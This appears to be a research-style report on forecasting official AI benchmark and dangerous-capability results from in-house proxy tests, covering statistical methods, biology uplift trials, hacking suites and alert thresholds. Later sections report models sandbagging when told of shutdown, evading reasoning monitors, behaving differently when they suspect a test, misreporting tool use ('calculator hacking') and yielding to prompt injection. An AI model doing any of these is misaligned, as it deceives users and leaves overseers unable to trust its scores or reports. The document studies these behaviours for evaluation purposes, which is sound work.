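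BenchPress predicted scores more accurately when the collection contained similar models, recently released models and a closely correlated benchmark. The researchers also trained a second model to estimate how reliable each prediction was. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20 percent of predictions it rated most reliable. The method is weak for models with an unusual mix of strengths, which are the models developers most need forecasts for.

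An official test with its own harness creates a further problem. BenchPress's table mixes developers' scores with outsiders' scores. It therefore predicts the score someone would probably publish for a model, which may differ from what a particular evaluator would measure. No statistical method could have predicted from such a table how much GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score would depend on the harness.

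A language model can also make this kind of forecast. The researchers showed GPT-5.5 the scores of the five most similar models and asked it for the missing one. Its median error was 3.50 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 when it didn't, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress. Some of the advantage from seeing the names may come from memorized leaderboards, which wouldn't help with a model released after GPT-5.5 was trained.

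Helm and colleagues predict a model's score on a new test from the scores of similar models. Two models count as similar if they give answers with similar meanings to similar questions. When the model had answered no questions from the new test, the average error was 7.0 points in a collection of 45 models and 10.4 in one of 93. Filling in the missing scores from the known scores alone gave errors of 9.6 and 10.5 points, so using the answers helped substantially only in the first collection.

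### Models stronger than those used for the fit

Researchers often check forecasting methods by fitting them on a random subset of models and testing them on the rest. *SimBA* (2025) fits on 80 percent of models and tests on the other 20 percent, and finds that small neural networks predict the remaining datasets less well than simpler regression methods. But a random split puts strong and weak models in both groups, whereas a developer usually wants to forecast the score of a model that is better than all its earlier ones.

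Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods that predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. They tested the methods in two ways on each of 19 benchmarks. In the first test, they split the models at random into one group for fitting and one for testing. In the second, they fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30 percent. The table shows the average error in points.

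| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct on the 50 questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the 50 answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Percentage correct with a statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression went from the best of these four methods to by far the worst. Adding more questions hardly helped. With 200 questions, regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain percentage. This is probably because regression pulls its forecasts toward the scores it was fitted on, which were all low.

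The error also grew for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed from that of the earlier models. So a developer whose new model is a small update of the last one can expect regression to help, but after a jump in ability or a change in training method, the raw score may be the better forecast.

That advice depends on the 50 questions being a random sample of the official test. The raw score is a less safe forecast for a developer that wrote its own questions, because they may be harder or easier than the official ones. Publishing a random sample of the questions is an easy and effective way for a test's owner to help developers forecast their scores.

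### Giving every model the same practice

Models can rank differently on two tests because their developers trained them on different types of question. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, remove this difference by giving every model the same training before each test. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 models on the benchmark's own training questions, used a separate validation set to choose the best version of each model, and then tested that version. This produced 1,464 trained models.

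Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means the share of model pairs ranked in the same order rose from 76 to 88 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of open-ended factual questions, was the largest outlier, and its average τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

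This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from uneven preparation rather than from differences in the models' abilities. The result can help a company choose an open model to train further, since the best choice on one test will probably be a good choice on another.

This method is less useful for forecasting an official score. The evaluator will test the model without extra practice, so the ranking of models after practice may be the wrong one to predict. The method also requires at least 1,000 training questions per benchmark and access to the models' weights, which rules out comparisons with competitors' closed models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger and may have had so much practice already that more would change little.

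### Comparing a model with an expert's solution

Early in training, a model may score zero on a hard test whether it is close to solving the questions or far from it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* instead measures how well the model predicts an expert's written solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the steps before it.

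The researchers feed the question and the expert's solution to the model. At each token t, they record a measurement m, such as whether the expert's token is among the five that the model considers most likely. They also assign a weight w, for example a higher one where the model is uncertain. The result for one solution is the weighted average

Φ = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ.

If a solution has four tokens and three of them are among the model's top five, the plain average is 0.75. If the missed token is the decisive one, with a weight of 0.6, and the others have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.4.

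Pairing each of ten measurements with each of eight kinds of weight gives 80 metrics. To rank 18 models on six hard tests, the researchers used four of the tests to learn how to combine the 80 metrics, then applied the combination to the other two. The predicted rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores. The best single metric, chosen the same way, reached 0.54, and the usual measure of how well a model predicts ordinary web text reached 0.36.

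How well models predict text is a better guide to their benchmark rankings when they have all first received the same training. In Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's 2025 preprint on train-before-test, this training raised the agreement between models' text-prediction rankings and their benchmark rankings from 0.48 to 0.74.

The expert-solution method can also forecast the score itself during training. The evidence comes from one training run of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B. The researchers fitted curves to its early checkpoints and forecast its accuracy on ten easier tests after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from text prediction and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training. The method was the most accurate on five of the ten tests. The researchers call it comparable on the other five, which is too generous,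 because on one of them, OpenBookQA, it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from the amount of training was almost exactly right.

Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, argues that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to get than the full test environment. That is surely right for a test that needs laboratory work or human graders. But the experiments used solutions to the tests' own questions, and a developer facing a secret test doesn't have those. The developer would have to use solutions to similar questions, and any difference between those questions and the official ones would also affect the forecast. The researchers haven't tried the method on agent tasks, where the expert's solution may be only one of many good ones.

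### Estimating accuracy with few or no answers

Some test owners release questions without answers, as Kaggle does with its test data. A developer can then see how its model behaves on the real questions but can't grade the answers.

One option is the confidence-threshold method of Garg and colleagues. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on the proxy. The threshold is chosen so that the model's confidence is above it on 70 percent of the proxy questions. If that threshold is 0.62, and the model's confidence is above 0.62 on only 58 percent of the official questions, the forecast is 58 percent. The method fails if the model is confidently wrong about the official questions, for instance because they contain a trap that the proxy questions lack.

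A developer can also estimate accuracy from how often two models agree. If both answer yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement on 85 percent of questions would then imply an accuracy of 92 percent. But models tend to make the same mistakes. The ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared were both right or both wrong 85 percent of the time, although their accuracy was only about 75 percent, so assuming independent mistakes would have overestimated it by 17 points. A developer can reduce this error by measuring how agreement relates to accuracy on its proxy, as long as the relationship is the same on the official test.

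Prediction-powered inference combines a few correct grades with many cheap, unreliable ones. Suppose a developer has a model's answers to 10,000 questions and can afford expert grading for a random 200. The experts mark 61 percent of the 200 correct. An automatic grader marks 66 percent of the same 200 correct and 70 percent of the other 9,800, so by its grades the 200 are 4 points worse than the rest. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 61 + 0.98 × (70 − 66), or about 65 percent, where 0.98 is the share of questions the experts did not grade.

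If the 200 answers are a random sample, the automatic grader can be too strict or too lenient without biasing the result, because the same error appears in both of its percentages and cancels out. The method helps more when the automatic and expert grades are more strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, it reduces the variance by at most about half, the same reduction as doubling the number of expert grades.

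Zhang and colleagues used a related method for the statistical correction in the table of stronger models, replacing the automatic grader with predictions based on earlier models' results. It was the only one of the 11 methods that beat the plain percentage on stronger models, but its advantage was slight once the sample reached 200 questions.

When a developer uses its own questions, prediction-powered inference makes the proxy score more precise but does not correct for the difference between the proxy and the official test. It would help an official evaluator more, since the evaluator has the official questions and often too few expert graders.

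### Which methods suit a secret test

When the official questions are fully secret, a developer can normally use only linking, regression and prediction from other benchmarks, because all they need from the official test is earlier models' scores. The other methods need the owner's cooperation or answer a somewhat different question.

| Method | Predicts | Needs | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Score | Earlier models with both scores, or shared questions | The gap depends on the type of model |
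| Regression | Score, with an interval | Earlier models with both scores | The new model is much stronger or built differently |
| IRT | Score and order | Answers to individual questions, plus anchors | The model fails on some type of question for reasons other than ability |
| Other benchmarks | Score and order | Public scores of many models | No earlier model has similar strengths, or the harness differs |
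| Train-before-test | Order after practice | Model weights and training questions | The evaluator tests models without extra practice |
| Expert solutions | Mainly order | Expert solutions and the model's token probabilities | The solutions are to a different kind of question |
| Confidence thresholds | Score | Official questions without answers | The model is confidently wrong |
| Agreement between models | Score | Official questions without answers, and several models | The models share more mistakes than on the proxy |
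| Prediction-powered inference | Score | A random sample of correct grades | The sample comes from a different pool than the official test |

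## How well in-house safety tests have matched outside results

Few models have both an in-house and an outside score for dangerous capabilities, so most forecasting methods have too little data. Even the official tests are stand-ins for the real concern, which is that someone will use a model to build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

### From exam questions to real harm

The cheapest tests are multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory problems. Other tests give the model software tools and a longer task, such as analyzing a virus's genome or carrying out a multi-stage cyberattack. Researchers can also measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Nobody can take the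 final step of testing whether people could carry out an attack with the model's help, so researchers substitute harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

Two models can score similarly on one of these tests and very differently on another. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives five models' scores on WMDP's biology questions, on VCT and on BioDesign Tools, a set of five computational biology tasks that Meta developed with the company Faculty. The last column shows the average score across those five tasks.

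| Model | WMDP biology | VCT | BioDesign Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Muse Spark | 88.4 | 49.7 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 41.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9 | 26.1 | 17.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick trails the leader by 4 points on WMDP and by 42 points on BioDesign Tools. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but models next to each other in the WMDP ranking are less than 2 points apart, so chance could easily have changed the order on that test.

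Hacking tests can be more realistic, because an evaluator can attack real software on its own machines without hurting anyone. Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three test suites of increasing realism.

| Suite | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges | Short network attacks | 94% | 100% |
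| Atomic Challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges | Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

A developer whose proxy contained only short tasks would have seen gains of 1 to 15 points. On the two more realistic suites, the success rate more than doubled.

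Irregular groups the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions poorly matched how two models performed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges, 15 percent of the Medium ones and 17 percent of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent, and neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. A developer that chooses proxy tasks by how hard experts expect them to be can therefore misjudge how hard they are for a model.

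Studies with people are rare mainly because they are slow and expensive. A computer can run WMDP's 1,681 biology and chemistry questions with little human effort. The largest laboratory trial so far ran for eight weeks with 153 participants, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models before it ended.

### Few models have both kinds of result

Developers' 2026 safety reports often mention outside testing but seldom let readers compare scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the company's Critical level for hacking, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, an outside tester, found that the model could exploit unknown flaws in widely used software but could not break into fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because "well-protected"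 and "fully hardened" are different standards, neither of which is quantified.

The other comparisons are similarly loose. Anthropic concluded that Claude Fable 5.1 remains well below its human researchers at AI research, and reported that METR's outside test findings were consistent with this. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2, one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk. Meta's report on Muse Spark includes findings from two outside testers, Gray Swan and Apollo Research.

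| Model | Subject | In-house result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Meets the Critical threshold | Irregular: 86 of 226 real-target challenges solved |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AI research | Well below human researchers | METR: consistent with this |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Below CB-2 | Reviewers: probably below CB-2 |
| Muse Spark | Resisting hidden instructions | Third of four models | Gray Swan: last of four |
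| Muse Spark | Underperforming on purpose | Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points | Apollo Research: 32 percent |
| Muse Spark | Suspecting a test | 10.9 percent of samples | Apollo Research: highest rate it has observed |

These six pairs are too few to estimate a typical gap, and the two results in each pair use different scales. They also aren't a fair sample, because four of the outside results come from the developer's own report. Developers may be more willing to publish outside results that agree with their in-house tests than ones that disagree, although Meta published both.

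The most informative comparison is on prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file tells the model to do something its user didn't ask for. In Meta's own test, Muse Spark resisted these attacks better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. In Gray Swan's test, 6.7 percent of attacks on Muse Spark succeeded, compared with 1.0 percent for Gemini. Meta also ran AgentDojo, a public test, and there too Muse Spark was the weakest of the four models. AgentDojo therefore predicted Muse Spark's place in Gray Swan's ranking better than Meta's own test did, perhaps because Meta's test covered only research tasks.

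The two figures for deliberate underperformance come from different set-ups. Apollo's prompts made the stakes more explicit than Meta's by describing exactly how the score would affect the model's release.

A developer and an outside evaluator can use the same test but report different measures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59 percent, but it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios, or 90 percent, at least once. If the developer published the second figure and the evaluator the first, the two would differ by 31 points even though the results were identical. The two parties may also use different versions of a test. Meta lists Muse Spark's score of zero on a 10-scenario version alongside GPT-5.4's 11 percent, which OpenAI measured on an earlier version with 11 scenarios.

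For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five hacking tests alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute on simulated networks. It concludes from all the tests together that the model is better than Opus 4.8 and worse than Mythos 5. Because this conclusion combines the results, it doesn't show whether the in-house and outside tests agreed.

### Biology: novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Models now beat experts on many written biology tests. Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent on VCT, more than twice the average for human experts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute, likewise finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on some of the institute's chemistry and biology tasks. Two studies published in February 2026 examined whether beginners with such a model can do more than beginners without one.

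In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They randomly assigned each of the 47 participants with a science or engineering background to one of the two conditions. The other ten alternated between conditions from task to task, which allows a comparison within each person but isn't random.

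AI raised the participants' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent.

The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2 percent and novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert-level questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, which may explain part of the lead.

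Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the experiment into a laboratory. From June 26 to August 22, 2025, 153 people worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The participants had little laboratory experience, though half were studying or had studied a biological science. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants AI and the internet, and 76 the internet only. The AI came from the same three companies and was largely of the same generation as in the computer study, but with the safety filters off.

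The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, on a computer | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| All computer tasks | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 |
| Growing cells, in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The last ratio is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, because only nine people finished all three tasks. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. So AI probably helped somewhat, but much less than it did on the computer tasks.

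Before the results came in, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The trial can't rule out that ratio of 2.25, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the forecasts of how many people would finish were too high, since the AI group finished about a fifth as often as predicted.

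Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why good test scores didn't carry over. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

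Developers can't use these results to convert test scores into uplift. The two studies had different participants and tasks, and the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The models are also well over a year old. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better-trained users could do more.

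### How weak elicitation makes a score too low

A developer has good reason to get a model's best performance when advertising it, but a low score is more convenient on a dangerous-capability test. The developer can get one without being dishonest, by leaving out a useful tool or stopping the model too early. The model may then perform well below what a determined user could get from it. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's public score on ARC-AGI-3, and leaving them off in a dangerous-capability test would have made the model look weaker and therefore safer.

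Refusals have a similar effect. Suppose a model would answer 80 percent of questions correctly but refuses a quarter of them at random. It scores 60 percent if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong and 80 percent if the evaluator drops them. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they tested AI alone on their long virology task, whereas Meta dropped them. Dropping refusals can also mislead if the model refuses mostly the hardest questions.

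Testers usually try to avoid refusals by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't had the training that teaches it to refuse. Muse Spark's helpful-only version still refused so many questions about weapons that Meta had to add instructions to get around the refusals.

Those questions came from a set of 44 tasks that Meta and Faculty designed to cover the steps where a would-be attacker is most likely to get stuck. Muse Spark earned at least half the available points on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones. Meta ran these tasks on an isolated computer cluster, without internet access or other tools, and describes the results as a lower bound.

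Because the tasks are secret, Meta couldn't send them to other companies' servers, so it compared Muse Spark only with three unnamed open models. One of them also graded every answer, including its own. That model matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three groups of tasks, perhaps partly because it gave higher scores to answers in its own style.

People can also elicit too little from a model. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Using it more skillfully might still have helped, and Hong and colleagues think their four hours of AI training may have been too little.

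A developer and an outside evaluator can get matching results even when both elicit the model's abilities poorly. If both give the model an hour for work that takes it a day, their scores will be similar and too low. Testers can check for this by raising the effort in steps. If a model solves 20 percent of tasks in one hour, 30 percent in four and 40 percent in sixteen, its score is still rising, so 40 percent isn't its limit.

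### What model reports leave out

Outsiders can spot weak elicitation only if the developer describes how it ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports on chemical and biological testing often contain too little information for outsiders to judge its quality. Their standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), lists 28 things to report in six categories, with examples of good practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports predate the standard, so any omissions reflect what was normal at the time rather than a failure to comply.

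Several developers share more with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, so someone outside the company can check the work. This answers part of the criticism, but other experts still can't suggest improvements to a method they haven't seen.

A more basic objection is that, even with full disclosure, test results may not support the safety claims companies base on them. If a model beats virologists on VCT, a company that calls it safe has to explain why the score doesn't matter. The laboratory trial offers one explanation, but only for models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers must either show that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards.

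Some companies now acknowledge uncertainty in their own risk judgments. Meta decided it couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would contribute seriously to chemical or biological attacks, so it treated the model as high-risk and relied on safeguards. Anthropic said its judgment on Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The reviewers who agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 still considered this level of testing too shallow for stronger models, and recommended new tests, more studies with people and independent risk assessments.

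If developers rely on safeguards, their tests of those safeguards also have to be good proxies. Meta AI, the product built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions. In another of Meta's tests, attackers who adapted their approach over several turns got Muse Spark to break general content rules 44.6 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because the second test covered other topics and left out the product's extra safeguards. Still, a high refusal rate on single requests is weak evidence of how well safeguards would resist a persistent attacker. In the computer study of 2025 models, 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

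### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Meta used a language model to look for this suspicion in Muse Spark's written reasoning. According to the summary of Meta's report, it appeared in 19.8 percent of samples on public tests and 2.0 percent on internal ones, but a later section gives 17.6 and 1.0 percent.

Meta's detailed results explain part of this discrepancy. The six public tests average 17.6 percent, or 19.8 percent without IHEval. Both averages weight each test equally regardless of its number of samples, so neither is a share of all samples. Pooling the samples gives 9.9 percent for the public tests and 1.2 percent for the internal ones, which is still an eightfold difference.

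Meta suggests that the model had read about the public tests during training, or that the internal ones looked more realistic. The subject of a test probably matters as well, because an order to lie looks like a test even if the test has never been published. The highest rates, about 36 percent, were on two versions of DeceptionBench, which pressures the model to deceive. The internal tests cover flattery and unclear requests.

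Keeping a test private evidently doesn't stop models from recognizing it as a test. When Apollo Research ran its internal tests on Muse Spark, the model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. For every kind of test, including two that OpenAI keeps private, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of the records as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

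A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes a test less accurate only if it changes what the model does. On three public tests, Muse Spark's results differed significantly depending on whether it had voiced suspicion. The largest difference was on AbstentionBench, where the right response can be to decline to answer. Muse Spark did this correctly in 82 percent of the samples where it voiced suspicion and 57 percent of the others. Since it voiced suspicion in only 8.5 percent of samples, this would have raised its overall score by about 2 points. That estimate may be too high, because a question with an obvious catch is easier both to recognize as a test and to answer correctly. It may also be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

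A model might answer dangerous-capability tests badly on purpose to avoid restrictions. Muse Spark's responses to Meta's chemistry and biology tests rarely expressed suspicion, with a highest rate of 2.1 percent. Its accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average when Meta told it that models with too much dangerous knowledge would be shut down, and by about 32 points when Meta instructed it to underperform.

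Software that read Muse Spark's reasoning caught 91 to 94 percent of the cases where the model underperformed as instructed, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring, because that model could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model underperformed in every test without being told to, its in-house and outside scores would both be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

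### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also make a behavior test useless by training on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models, including a test of how they behave in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero.

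A developer that trained directly on such cases and used the test as its proxy would have expected an improvement that the audits didn't find.

The remedy is to keep some tests entirely separate from training. OpenAI says which of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra it built after training the model. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data.

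### Forecasting behavior after release

A developer can eventually check its forecasts of everyday misbehavior against how the model behaves with users. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

1. They took real conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An AI grader counted misbehavior in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. These rates were the forecast.
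4. After release, the same grader counted misbehavior in real conversations with the new model.

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, though it had updated the method after the model came out.

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the same 13, about what you would expect from guessing.

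Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the new method beat the older tests in 6 of 9 categories, but overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful when behavior changes, but a developer doesn't know in advance when that will happen.

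The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the test environment. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the environment, such as tools that worked differently, and not from a change in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

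Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a single comparison.

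The method provides little information about very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Catastrophic misuse could be at least that rare, so developers still need to test directly for dangerous abilities.

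## Setting danger thresholds when only a proxy score is available

On a dangerous-capability test, a proxy score that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, because it can lead the developer to clear a model that has already reached the danger threshold, the capability level at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer can allow for this error by setting an alert level some way below the threshold and acting when the proxy score reaches it.

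### Calculating the alert level

Suppose the danger threshold is a score of T on the official test, and that

official score = proxy score + b + error.

Here b is the average amount by which official scores exceed proxy scores, or the mean proxy-to-official gap with its sign reversed. The error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s.

A model with a proxy score of P reaches the threshold if its error is at least T − P − b. The developer decides how large a chance of this it will tolerate, and looks up z, the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with that probability. The model's chance equals the tolerated miss rate when T − P − b = z·s. Solving for P gives the alert level:

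A = T − b − z·s.

If T is 50, b is 5, s is 8 and the tolerated miss rate is 5 percent, then z is 1.645 and the alert level is 50 − 5 − 13.2, or about 32. A model just below 32 on the proxy has a 5 percent chance of scoring 50 or more on the official test, and a model at 25 has a 0.6 percent chance. A developer that corrected only for the bias would raise the alert at a proxy score of 45, when the chance is 50 percent. A developer that used the uncorrected proxy score would raise it at 50, when the chance is 73 percent.

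### With only four or five earlier models

The developer has to estimate b and s from earlier models that took both tests. Suppose there are five, and their official scores differed from their proxy scores by −3, −3, 5, 13 and 13 points. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 8, the same values as before, but now both are uncertain. The alert level becomes

A = T − b − t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of earlier models and t replaces z with a larger multiplier that depends on n.

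| Earlier models | Alert level, 5% miss rate | Alert level, 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| b and s known exactly | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 30.8 | 24.2 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 26.3 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 18.0 | Below zero |

If the developer used the simpler formula with estimates from five models, its miss rate at the alert level would be about 10 percent, twice what it intended. Most of the excess comes from uncertainty in s, because a standard deviation of 8 estimated from five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5 to 23.

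Even the corrected formula assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, which Ryan Greenblatt's ARC-AGI-1 system did not. The regression on the other four systems put its chance of reaching 35 percent on the hidden tasks below 5 percent, but it scored 43 percent. If 35 percent had been a danger threshold, an evaluator relying on that regression would have wrongly cleared the system.

### What false alarms cost

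A low alert level produces many false alarms. At an alert level of 32, a model that only just triggers the alarm is 95 percent likely to be below the danger threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the developer should act when the chance of danger exceeds F/(F + M). A tolerated miss rate of 5 percent therefore makes sense if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

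For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, a ratio of 19 seems far too low. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the tolerated miss rate is 0.1 percent and the alert level falls to about 20, even if b and s are known exactly. If they are estimated from only five earlier models, the alert level falls below zero, so no proxy score could clear a model. A developer in that position needs better evidence rather than a different alert level.

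The developer can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. An alert might first lead to more testing, and to burdensome safeguards only if the result is still worrying. OpenAI did something like this with the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after further tests, *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold.

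OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its monitoring in August, partly because of this evidence and partly because of a security incident involving its agents. The new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a small sacrifice compared with abandoning a model.

### The margins companies use

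The formula needs a threshold score, but companies mostly define their thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Somebody has to decide what test score corresponds to that ability. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will settle the question.

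Anthropic used to have a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a test should give warning while a model was still about a factor of six in training compute away from being dangerous. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its 2024 tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its methods and relied on rough predictions instead. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, although Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have lowered the results much.

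A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy didn't give a number for this margin, so readers can't check whether the company has kept to it.

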